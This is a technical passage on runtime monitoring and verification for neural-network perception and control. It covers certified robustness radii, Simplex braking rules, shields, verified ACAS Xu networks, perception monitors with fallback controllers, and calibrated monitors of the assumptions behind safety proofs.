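| Required radius | ResNet-50: certified | ResNet-50: certified answers that are wrong | Vision transformer: certified | Vision transformer: certified answers that are wrong |
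|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 24% | 91.8% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 17% | 79.0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 13% | 68.4% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 10% | 59.8% | 19% |

Some of these errors may be faults in ImageNet's labels, but probably not most of them. An answer with a larger radius is more likely to be right. For the vision transformer, raising the monitor's required radius from 0 to 0.75 would remove 64 percent of the wrong answers and 19 percent of the correct answers that had passed. About one in five accepted answers would still be wrong.

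The link between radius and correctness is therefore a statistical finding, so the check counts as data-based. If the labelled images used to establish that link don't represent the conditions of use, the miss rate can be wrong even if every proof is right. Liu and colleagues also left out inputs that belong to none of the network's classes, so their results do not show how the radius behaves on unfamiliar objects.

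For some methods, the proof does not change which images the monitor rejects. The smoothing radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ depends only on the winner's share of the votes, so a threshold on the radius is equivalent to a threshold on the vote share, which is an ordinary output monitor. In a network whose class scores all have the same Lipschitz constant $K$, the radius from the rejection formula is the winner's lead over its closest rival divided by $2K$, so a threshold on the radius is equivalent to a threshold on the lead. In both cases, the proof establishes how large a change the answer can withstand, but the monitor finds the same errors without it. A verifier that examines the network around each image can rank images differently, because it accounts for how steeply the scores change there.

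### Widening the stored patterns in advance

Monitors that compare a network's activations with those recorded in training often raise false alarms over trivial changes. Chih-Hong Cheng had this problem on a laboratory race track, with a network that computed a vehicle's next waypoints from camera images. Slight changes in daylight could produce activations outside the recorded ones. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng uses verification to widen the stored patterns before deployment.

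For each training image, the method considers every image that differs from it by at most $\Delta$ in any pixel. It calculates interval bounds layer by layer to get a lowest value $l_j$ and a highest value $u_j$ for each monitored neuron $j$. The monitor stores this range instead of a single value. In a box monitor, each side of the box runs from the smallest $l_j$ to the largest $u_j$ over all training images.

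In the earlier example, the box of stop-sign activations was [0.2, 0.5] by [0.8, 1.4]. If the bounds show that small image changes can move the first neuron by up to 0.05 and the second by up to 0.01, the new box is [0.15, 0.55] by [0.79, 1.41]. It accepts the correct answer at (0.51, 1.20), which used to cause a false alarm, and still rejects the error at (0.40, 1.42), which got through when both sides were enlarged by 10 percent. The new box does better because it is widened only as far as small changes can move each neuron. This advantage isn't guaranteed, because the new box could have accepted the error too if the second neuron had been the sensitive one.

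For on/off patterns, the bounds sometimes show that a neuron stays on, or stays off, whatever the small change. If they allow both, the monitor accepts either state. A pattern of "on, either, either, off" therefore stands for four patterns, but the binary decision diagram can store them without listing each one by leaving out the two middle neurons. If every pattern had to be listed, a training image with 20 undecided neurons would add about a million. Cheng also describes a finer version that divides each neuron's values into four ranges instead of two.

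This guards against false alarms by guaranteeing that the monitor never raises an alarm for an image within $\Delta$ of a training image. The proof covers every change of that size, so engineers don't have to collect examples.

In the race-track test, the share of normal images that caused an alarm fell from 0.62 to 0.125 percent. At ten images per second, that would be one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still too often for a vehicle that stops at each alarm. Cheng writes that the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed "roughly the same", but gives no figures and calls the evaluation preliminary. Some monitors in the test had no false alarms but hardly ever raised any alarm.

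The method cannot reduce misses, because the new monitor accepts everything the old one accepted and more. Loose interval bounds make this problem worse, since the monitor may then accept activations that no slightly changed image can produce. This looseness tends to build up from layer to layer. Cheng's method can limit this buildup by starting the calculation at a later layer, but the guarantee then covers small changes in the network's intermediate values rather than in its input pixels.

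The guarantee can also make the monitor miss errors. If the network misclassifies a training image, the monitor cannot raise an alarm for any image within $\Delta$ of it. Engineers can avoid this by building the monitor only from correctly classified training images, as Guérin and colleagues recommended for ordinary monitors. If they also prove that the network's answer does not change within $\Delta$ of those images, the monitor is right to raise no alarm there, provided that such small changes never change the object's true class.

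### Detectors with certified scores

Small changes can also affect a detector of unfamiliar inputs. An attacker might alter a photograph of an unknown object slightly so that the detector treats it as familiar. Smoothing can rule this out near a given image. Cohen and colleagues mention a later generalisation of their theorem that applies to any score between 0 and 1, including a detector's score for how unfamiliar an image is. Let $S(x)$ be the detector's average score over noisy copies of $x$. For every image $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$,

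$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; S(x') \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and a road-sign monitor, which sounds an alarm at a score of 0.5 or more, gives a photograph of a shoe a score of 0.95. Every image within 0.25 of the photograph scores at least 0.87, and the alarm is certain to sound for every image within 0.82. The upper bound works the same way for familiar images. If an ordinary road sign scores 0.1, nobody can cause a false alarm by changing the image by less than 0.64.

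Estimating $S(x)$ takes many noisy runs, just as certifying a classifier does. A detector with a known Lipschitz constant $K$ would not need them, since its score can change by at most $Kr$ within distance $r$. An engineer could also do the calculation before deployment, on stored unfamiliar images, to measure how well the detector resists tampering.

None of this makes the detector better at recognising objects missing from the collection. The certificate guarantees that the detector makes the same decision on an image and its close neighbours, whether or not that decision is right. If a Belgian sign unknown to the network gets a score of 0.05, the same formula proves that the monitor will raise no alarm for any image within 0.82 of it.

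## Verified regions, shields and fallback controllers

A certificate for an image covers only the network's output, but an accident also depends on what the vehicle does next. Engineers can therefore leave the network unverified and prove safety by restricting which of its actions are carried out. In these designs, a model-based rule decides whether to allow an action, and a verified controller takes over when the rule blocks it.

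### A simple controller behind a complex one

The basic pattern is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has an unverified controller that performs well, a simple verified controller, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

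Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a checker examines the result. If the result is wrong, the system sorts the list again with BubbleSort, a slow method that is simple enough to prove correct. The combined system always returns a sorted list, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this holds even if a person does the sorting. BubbleSort sets a lower limit on speed, which engineers can raise by verifying a faster method.

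A vehicle is harder to protect because it cannot undo an action. The rule has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the vehicle to safety. Engineers therefore look for a set of states from which the simple controller provably avoids harm, and they let the complex controller act only if its next action cannot take the vehicle out of that set.

Simplex differs from an ensemble, which relies on several components failing differently. According to Foo's summary of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha found that dividing effort among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions matters more.

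### The braking rule

A short rule is enough for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $d$ its distance to the obstacle, $b$ the guaranteed braking deceleration, and $A$ the engine's maximum acceleration. Let $\tau$ be the reaction time, which is the longest possible delay between a check that the car passes and the moment the brakes take hold if it fails the next check.

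In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can during the reaction time. The car then covers $v\tau + \tfrac12 A\tau^2$ and reaches a speed of $v + A\tau$. Stopping from a speed $s$ takes a distance of $s^2/(2b)$, so the car may continue only if

$$d > v\tau + \tfrac12 A\tau^2 + \frac{(v+A\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with $A = 2$ and $b = 6$ metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the three terms are 3.00, 0.04 and 19.76 metres. The car must start braking if the obstacle is closer than 22.8 metres.

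| Speed | Dry road ($b = 6$) | Wet road ($b = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 22.8 m | 42.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 83.1 m | 160.1 m |

The proof is by induction. A car that passes a check can still stop in time, whatever the complex controller does before the brakes take effect. If it passes the next check, the same is true. If it fails, it brakes, and the previous check ensured that it has enough room to stop. A car that passes the first check therefore never reaches the obstacle, even if the network's outputs are random numbers.

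The proof depends on the numbers in the rule. A rule written for dry roads lets a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a wet road come within 83 metres of an obstacle, when it needs 160 metres to stop. Moving obstacles also need more room. If a pedestrian may walk towards the car at 1.5 metres per second during the 2.8 seconds it takes to stop, the rule must add about 4 metres. A pedestrian at the kerb is a harder case, because a rule that assumed anyone might step out at any moment would make a car in town brake almost constantly.

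### Rules derived from a proof

For more complicated vehicles, engineers can easily make mistakes when writing such a rule by hand. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the rule from the safety proof. The engineer first describes the vehicle in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. The description allows more than one controller. For the car, it permits any acceleration from $-b$ to $A$ when there is enough room, and only full braking otherwise. The engineer then proves that no permitted behaviour leads to a collision.

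ModelPlex next works out which real decisions and movements the model permits, and turns the answer into plain arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly. For a chosen acceleration $a$, the check on the car's controller becomes

$$\Big(-b \le a \le A \;\text{ and }\; d > v\tau + \tfrac12 A\tau^2 + \tfrac{(v+A\tau)^2}{2b}\Big) \;\text{ or }\; a = -b.$$

Another check compares the car's motion with the model. If the car is 40 metres from the obstacle, travels at 15 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it should be 36.96 metres away after 0.2 seconds. If the sensor then reports 36.5 metres, the obstacle has moved or a measurement is wrong. Either way, the proof no longer covers the situation, and the monitor triggers the brakes. In practice, the check needs some tolerance for measurement noise.

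Before deployment, a verifier can also try to prove that a neural network chooses only actions from a permitted set. If it succeeds, the system doesn't need to check each decision in operation. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general way to link such sets to neural controllers and prove that the controllers stay safe for an unlimited time.

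### Checking actions only where the network is unproven

Many networks satisfy a safety property for most inputs but not all. A shield checks each action against a safety requirement and replaces any that would violate it. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied shields for simulated robots that learn by trial and error. They trained more than 250 controllers for each of two navigation tasks and kept the five best for each.

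In the simpler task, an agent crosses a flat area with obstacles. None of the five controllers had a collision in 100 trials, but a verifier found that each would act unsafely on some inputs. A full shield, which checks every action, prevented all collisions in a further test. Runs with the shield took 31 to 40 times as much computing time, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions.

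Corsi and colleagues reduced this cost by proving where the controller needs no shield. The preparation takes place before deployment:

1. A sampling program divides the space of possible inputs into boxes. It tests points in each box and keeps splitting until a box appears safe throughout or the program classes it as unsafe.
2. A complete verifier checks every box that appears safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe ones.
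3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, which numbered about 60,000 on average in the simpler task. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which costs time but does not reduce safety.
4. A solver can compress the list of unsafe boxes into one logical formula. Corsi and colleagues left this step out of their timing tests because it made the lookup slightly slower.
5. Another program builds the shield from the safety requirements and a description of how actions move the robot.

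During operation, the system looks up whether the current input lies in an unsafe box. If so, the shield checks the network's action and replaces it if necessary. Otherwise, the action goes ahead unchecked.

For the simpler task, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per controller. The shield then had to run for only 29 to 45 percent of decisions, and computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded controller. In the other task, where a robot navigates using local sensors, computing time fell from about 4.5 times that of the unshielded controller to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. The lookup probably accounts for much of the remaining extra time, since one of these robots used the shield for just 1.3 percent of decisions and still took 1.6 times as long.

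The team skipped the verifier in the robot task to save time, so there is only statistical evidence that those "safe" boxes are safe. With the verifier included, the size of the proven region affects speed but not safety, because the shield covers everything outside it. How well the shield works depends on how accurate its description of the robot's motion is.

### A small safety module behind a large model

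Verifiers cannot yet handle the large models that let robots follow spoken or written instructions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids this problem with a design called FEARL. A large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons uses this list and readings from dedicated safety sensors, such as laser distances, to choose the action.

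Only the small network needs a proof. A typical requirement is that the indoor robot must not turn left or drive forward when the three leftmost laser beams measure less than 20 centimetres. This requirement must hold for every list the large model could produce, so the robot cannot break it in a certified region, however badly the large model misreads the scene. A shield checks actions in the rest of the input space.

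The table shows the results in simulation. With the shield on, no robot violated a safety requirement.

| Task | Input space certified | Actions overridden | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat test arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, ready-made model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
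| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

A larger certified region does not always mean that the shield interferes less, although Corsi, Kim and Fox recommend enlarging it for that reason. In the two indoor rows, the ready-made model had more of its input space certified, but the shield overrode it nine times as often and its success rate fell by 12 points. Interference depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified part and chooses an unsafe action there.

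"Certified" is also weaker here than a proof. The program that certifies regions works by sampling, and its target is that, with 99.99 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of the certified space is wrongly certified. This is a share of the space, not of the robot's time. The bound on the rate of violations multiplies that 0.5 percent by the certified share and by how concentrated the robot's inputs are. If the inputs were spread evenly over just 1 percent of the space, the concentration would be 100. The bound for the indoor robot with the custom model would then be

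$$0.005 \times 100 \times 0.789 \approx 0.39,$$

or 39 percent of steps. The robots did far better than that, but the credit goes to the tests rather than to the certificate. A complete verifier, as in the 2024 design, would close this gap for a network of this size if it finished in time.

The team also ran a version of the indoor system on a real robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield on and collided in 27.8 percent of runs with it off. It reached its goal equally often in both cases. With only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield on could still be as high as 15 percent.

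### Collision avoidance with the original tables as backup

Engineers already have a complete specification for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. It chooses among five advisories: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. The standard version looks up the advisory in tables that take up about 4 gigabytes, and little memory of that size meets the requirements for aircraft. Neural networks can imitate the tables in far less space, 3 megabytes according to Pagetti (2023).

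Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the networks with a small extract from the tables. They divided the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are entries in the tables. For each box $l$, they tried to prove that

$$\text{decisions}_{\text{network}}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{\text{tables}}(l),$$

meaning that the network never gives an advisory in that box which the tables would not give somewhere in it. A fast, incomplete verifier settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Complete verifiers spent between 48 and 63 hours on the rest, depending on the network.

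In flight, a conventional program checks which box the aircraft is in. If the proof succeeded for that box, the network gives the advisory. Otherwise, the program reads the advisory from the stored extract. For the networks that Damour and colleagues trained, storing the boxes where the proof failed took about 4 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 170 of the 304,000 boxes. An earlier set of networks needed 974 kilobytes, or about 13 percent of the boxes.

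The researchers trained their networks on every entry in the tables and encouraged overfitting, which engineers usually try to avoid. Overfitting is harmless here because the tables contain the correct answer for every case. No such table exists for camera images, so the method does not extend to perception.

The proofs also cover only part of the system. To keep the number of boxes down, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft at values they consider the worst case "most of the time". Covering all speeds would require about 37 million boxes. At the same rate per box, that would take eight to ten months on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

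Agreement with the tables does not guarantee safety, either. Researchers compared the tables of a related system for large aircraft with a proven model of the encounter. Many advisories were safe, but in some situations following the tables could lead to a near collision. The researchers reported these situations to the developers.

### Contracts on observable signals

When engineers have no table and no model of motion, they can still write down how a network's outputs ought to behave over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, do this with a framework called FAME. Engineers state each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. For example,

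$$G\big((\text{dist} < 30 \wedge \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf} > 0.8)\big)$$

means that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within 30 metres, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. Software turns the formula into a small monitor that reads the detector's output and raises an alarm if it breaks the rule.

Yang and Wang tested a similar rule on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector had to report any pedestrian in a 30-metre cone ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 ordinary scenes, the monitor raised no false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is below 3.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. In 100 scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's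 processor time.

A catch rate of 93.5 percent is hard to compare with the results of most learned monitors, which look much worse. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector's output broke the rule, and the monitor tests nearly the same thing. The result therefore shows mainly that the monitor applies its rule correctly. It provides little evidence of how well the monitor catches errors that the rule does not describe, such as a pedestrian whom the detector never reports.

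The two misses were of this kind. The detector labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence, and no rule covered that mistake. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, calls this an inherent problem of monitors, which may not recognise anything beyond their specification. Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. That rule would help in testing, but a monitor on the road cannot apply it, because that requires knowing which objects really are pedestrians.

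### When the rule's inputs come from a network

The same difficulty affects every design that relies on a physical rule. The braking rule needs the distance to the obstacle, and in many vehicles a neural network estimates that distance from camera images. Suppose the network places an obstacle 10 metres too far away. A car at 15 metres per second starts braking when the estimate falls below 22.8 metres, but by then the obstacle is at most 12.8 metres away. The car hits it at 8 metres per second or more, even though the rule and its proof are correct. If the network misses the obstacle, the car does not brake.

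This is the main objection to relying on model-based monitors, since it means they may only move the problem from the network's actions to its perception. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) observe in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that existing safety filters assume either perfect knowledge of the state or an estimate whose accuracy is always known.

One response is to give the rule its own sensors. In a test of FEARL on the real robot, the position-tracking system gave a wrong reading and the robot lost its way. It still avoided obstacles because the shield used only the laser scanner. However, a simple sensor can also miss obstacles. When a laser beam returned no valid reading, FEARL's software assigned it the maximum range of 3 metres, so a shiny surface that reflects the beam away would look like open space. Treating a missing reading as an obstacle would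 be safer but would cause more unnecessary stops.

Engineers can also allow for a limited error. If the distance may be wrong by 2 metres and the speed by 0.5 metres per second, the car in the example has to brake at 26.2 metres instead of 22.8. That is a small change, but the proof holds only while the error stays within those limits, and nobody can guarantee that for a camera network in all weather.

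The remaining option is to use a data-based monitor to detect when the error exceeds its limit. The monitor then has to detect only this one stated condition, early enough for a verified fallback to work, and no longer has to determine whether an action is safe.

### A perception monitor joined to a guaranteed stop

Sinha and colleagues built such a system for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from camera images. An estimate counts as reliable if it is within 1.3 metres and 7 degrees of the true values. The aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centre line.

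At every step, the controller computes two plans. The normal plan follows the runway using the network's estimates. The fallback plan stops the aircraft using only speed measurements from separate sensors. Both plans start with the same action, and the controller accepts them only if the fallback would keep the aircraft on the runway for every estimation error within the limits. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the aircraft can therefore carry out the rest of the fallback plan computed before the estimates became unreliable.

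The monitor is an autoencoder trained on the same images as the network, taken on clear mornings. Its alarm threshold comes from conformal calibration on 100 simulated runs. Successive camera frames are too similar to count as separate trials, so Sinha and colleagues used only the first moment in each run at which the estimate became unreliable. Those moments are independent because the runs are. If $n$ of the runs contain such a fault and $\delta$ is the chosen risk, the probability that the monitor misses a new fault is at most

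$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1},$$

provided the new run comes from the same mix of conditions and uses the same controller. Because the controller remains safe until a fault occurs and the fallback is safe after an alarm, the same figure also limits the chance that the aircraft leaves the runway.

Sinha and colleagues tested the system on 900 new runs, in which rain, snow or darkness could spoil the camera's view. The monitor's miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway in the reported runs. More than 80 percent of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed.

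As with any conformal calibration, the guarantee weakens if the weather differs from that of the calibration runs, and stricter limits require many more recorded faults. The system has no proven way to resume once the aircraft has stopped.

Taxiing is a favourable case because a stopped aircraft is safe. Sinha and colleagues also simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road and whose fallback was to land. Their controller slowed the drone near the road until it had a plan to land safely on the far side if the camera failed. A controller that looked for a landing plan only after the failure came down on the road. In another test, the camera failed during a landing, and the drone climbed away using only its orientation and velocity sensors. An aircraft on approach would need the same kind of fallback, with a proof that it works from every point where the camera might fail.

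## Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

In Sinha and colleagues' simulation of a taxiing aircraft, the safety proof covers position errors of up to 1.3 metres, and a learned monitor checks for larger ones. Most proofs about vehicles depend on several conditions like this limit. A proof shows that the vehicle is safe if all the conditions hold, but not whether they hold at a given moment. Monitors calibrated on data can estimate whether they do.

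### From a proof to a confidence figure

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step method for combining monitors with formal verification. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a calibrated monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs into one estimate of the probability that the proof applies.

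Engineers find the assumptions by dividing the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and running a closed-loop verifier on each. The boxes where the proof succeeds make up the full assumption. This assumption is usually too complicated to monitor as a whole, so engineers split it into simpler ones joined by "and" or "or". For example, if a vehicle needs only one of two redundant sensors, the assumption is that the first sensor works or the second one does.

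Each monitor then outputs a confidence $M$ between 0 and 1 that its assumption $A$ holds. Ruchkin and colleagues measure its accuracy in two main ways:

$$\text{expected calibration error} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(A \mid M) - M|\,\big],$$

$$\text{conservative calibration error} = \max_p \big[\,p - P(A \mid M = p)\,\big].$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the true frequency. Conservative calibration error is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the true frequency at any confidence level. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.4 the other half, and the assumption holds in 85 percent of the cases at 0.9 and 60 percent of those at 0.4. The expected error is the average of 0.05 and 0.20, or 0.125. The conservative error is 0.05, because the monitor is overconfident only at 0.9.

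Engineers reduce these errors by fitting a correction curve to recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held. They can penalise overconfidence more heavily during fitting, which usually makes the monitor more cautious but less accurate on average.

### Three assumptions, all required

Suppose the proof of a car's braking rule assumes a dry road, a distance estimate within 2 metres of the truth, and brakes that respond within 0.2 seconds. The monitors' confidences in these assumptions are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99, and there are several ways to combine them.

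| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.947 | no valid estimate that all three hold |
| Lowest single confidence | 0.90 | the highest possible chance that all three hold |
| Product | 0.846 | the chance if the assumptions are independent |
| 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.01) | 0.84 | the lowest possible chance under any dependence |

The average overstates safety, regardless of how the assumptions depend on one another. The three assumptions cannot all hold more often than the least certain one does, so the chance that they all hold is at most 0.90. If the car brakes whenever its confidence falls below 0.92, a monitor that uses the average will not raise an alarm.

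The chance that all three assumptions hold is lowest, at 0.84, when the violations never coincide, because each violation then rules out different cases. If heavy rain both wets the road and spoils the distance estimate, the violations overlap, and the chance that all three assumptions hold is higher than the product. A shared cause therefore makes the product more conservative when all the assumptions are required, although Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative simplification unless violations share a cause. Their warning does apply to assumptions joined by "or". Two sensors that each work 90 percent of the time give a 99 percent chance that at least one works if they fail independently, but only 90 percent if they always fail together.

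The product and the worst case are close here because there are few assumptions and all the confidences are high. For ten assumptions at 0.95 each, the product is 0.60 and the worst case 0.50, while the average is 0.95. A detailed proof with many assumptions can therefore produce frequent alarms even if each monitor's confidence is high. Calibration errors also add up. If each of the car's three monitors may overstate its confidence by 0.02, the worst case falls from 0.84 to 0.78.

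### When broken assumptions mean danger

The combined figure estimates the chance that the assumptions hold, but engineers want to know the chance that the vehicle is safe. The proof guarantees that the vehicle is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the vehicle is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. Any limit on how far the monitor overstates the chance that the assumptions hold therefore also limits how far it overstates the chance of safety.

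A limit on the error in both directions requires more, because a vehicle may stay safe after an assumption fails. Among real runs that the model cannot reproduce, at most a small share $e_1$ may be safe. Among modelled runs that break the assumptions, at most a small share $e_2$ may be safe. If the combined monitor's expected calibration error for the assumptions is at most $e_3$, then its error for safety is at most

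$$e_1 + e_2 + e_3.$$

Broken assumptions should usually mean danger. A proof that requires a dry road doesn't meet this condition if most obstacles are hundreds of metres away, since the car could stop on a wet road too. The monitor would then raise alarms in many safe situations.

Ruchkin and colleagues could bound the error of the combined confidence only for two monitors. Their bounds also require the two assumptions to be independent at each level of combined confidence, and each monitor to capture everything relevant about its assumption. Even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated, the bound allows the product of their confidences to overstate the true chance that both assumptions hold by as much as 0.25. It guarantees a chance of at least 0.25 when the product is 0.5, and at least 0.90 when the product is 0.95.

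The bound on expected error is also loose. In the mountain car experiment described below, the largest measured gaps between confidence and frequency were 0.157 for one monitor and 0.322 for the other. With these values, the formula for the product gives a limit of at least 0.53, while the measured error was 0.087. The evidence that the product works therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

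The mountain car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must first drive up the opposite slope to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Ruchkin and colleagues counted a run as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. Their proof assumed that the car's starting position and sensor errors lay in the verified region, and that the car moved according to the equations for the gentler of two hills. They simulated 2,002 runs, each on a randomly chosen hill.

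The other vehicle was a simulated underwater robot that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. The proof assumed that the robot's position and heading were in the verified region and that its motion and sensor readings fitted the equations. In each of the 194 runs, there was a 33 percent chance that a fin would stick and limit the robot's turning.

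Each vehicle had two monitors. The state monitor compared many simulated guesses about the vehicle's hidden state with the observations. The model monitor checked whether the last few observations fitted the equations. The table shows how well each monitor and each combination predicted safety. AUC, another name for AUROC, here measures how well they distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones.

| Monitor | Car: AUC | Car: expected error | Car: conservative error | Robot: AUC | Robot: expected error | Robot: conservative error |
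|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

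Combining the monitors clearly helped for the car. For the robot, the product predicted safety only slightly better than the state monitor alone, though it was less overconfident. The assumptions were a fairly good guide to danger, since only 18 percent of the car's cases and 6 percent of the robot's were safe when an assumption had failed.

Overconfidence is the more serious problem. At some confidence level, the product overstated the chance of safety by 18 percentage points for both vehicles. Logistic regression did better, but engineers must fit it to recordings of both monitors together, so separate teams cannot develop the monitors independently.

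Ruchkin and colleagues also repeated the calibration with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the robot, the product then understated safety at every level, by 31 points on average. For the car, it still overstated safety by about 18 points, because the model monitor had become more overconfident at levels above 90 percent. They suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning, not as the final assessment of safety.

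### Assumptions generated for a taxiing aircraft

Engineers can also use a program to work out the assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

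The method leaves out the camera and the network, which nobody can model precisely. It keeps a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and allows the position estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. A program then searches backwards from every unsafe state to find the sequences of estimates that could lead there. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption. Within the model, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay safe if and only if the network meets this assumption.

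In the smallest version, the model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right strips, and the heading into left, straight and right. Suppose an aircraft on the centre line gets a wrong estimate and turns right. In the model, it is now in the right strip and heading right. It will leave the taxiway unless it turns left next, so the monitor accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left, and aborts the run after any other estimate.

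The true position is not available during operation, so this monitor uses only the network's estimates. The starting position is known and the controller's response to each estimate is fixed, so the monitor can track where the modelled aircraft must be. The smallest monitor has seven states, one for each combination of strip and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. For a version with 101 strips, the program reduced a model with 92,709 states to a monitor with 301 in 82 seconds on a laptop.

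A version of the assumption that includes the true positions gives requirements for testing the network. For example, if the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right, the network is allowed to report the centre strip as long as it also reports a heading to the right, because the controller will still turn left. These requirements partly make up for the missing specification by stating which errors matter for safety without defining what a taxiway looks like in pixels.

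A separate verification tool confirmed that the model with the monitor never reaches an unsafe state. However, the system is less available because it sometimes aborts the run. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With the error rates given in their model, the chance of an abort by the second estimate is about 8 percent. An aircraft that can stop safely on the taxiway could tolerate some aborts, but at this rate it would rarely reach the runway.

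### Checking a learned certificate along the route

A barrier certificate is a function of the vehicle's state that proves safety if it meets certain conditions. In one common form, the function is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every starting state, and the vehicle's motion can never take it from positive to negative. Engineers can train a neural network to be the certificate, but they must then prove that it meets the conditions in every state, which may take too long.

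*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) proposed checking the conditions only in the states that the vehicle visits. The monitor uses successive observations to estimate how fast the certificate's value is changing, so it doesn't need equations of motion. Engineers use the violations it finds to retrain both the controller and the certificate. This monitoring is a form of testing, so it doesn't establish that the conditions hold in states the vehicle has yet to visit.

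Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, added a proof about future states. At each step, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach within a set time, given the limits on its controls. If the region contains no unsafe state, the vehicle continues. Otherwise, the monitor finds the part of the certificate's zero boundary in this region and verifies the conditions there. It checks one on/off pattern of the network's neurons at a time, which requires only simple inequalities. If a check fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

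This guarantee depends on the timing of the checks. If the fallback needs 5 seconds and the monitor observes the vehicle every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds.

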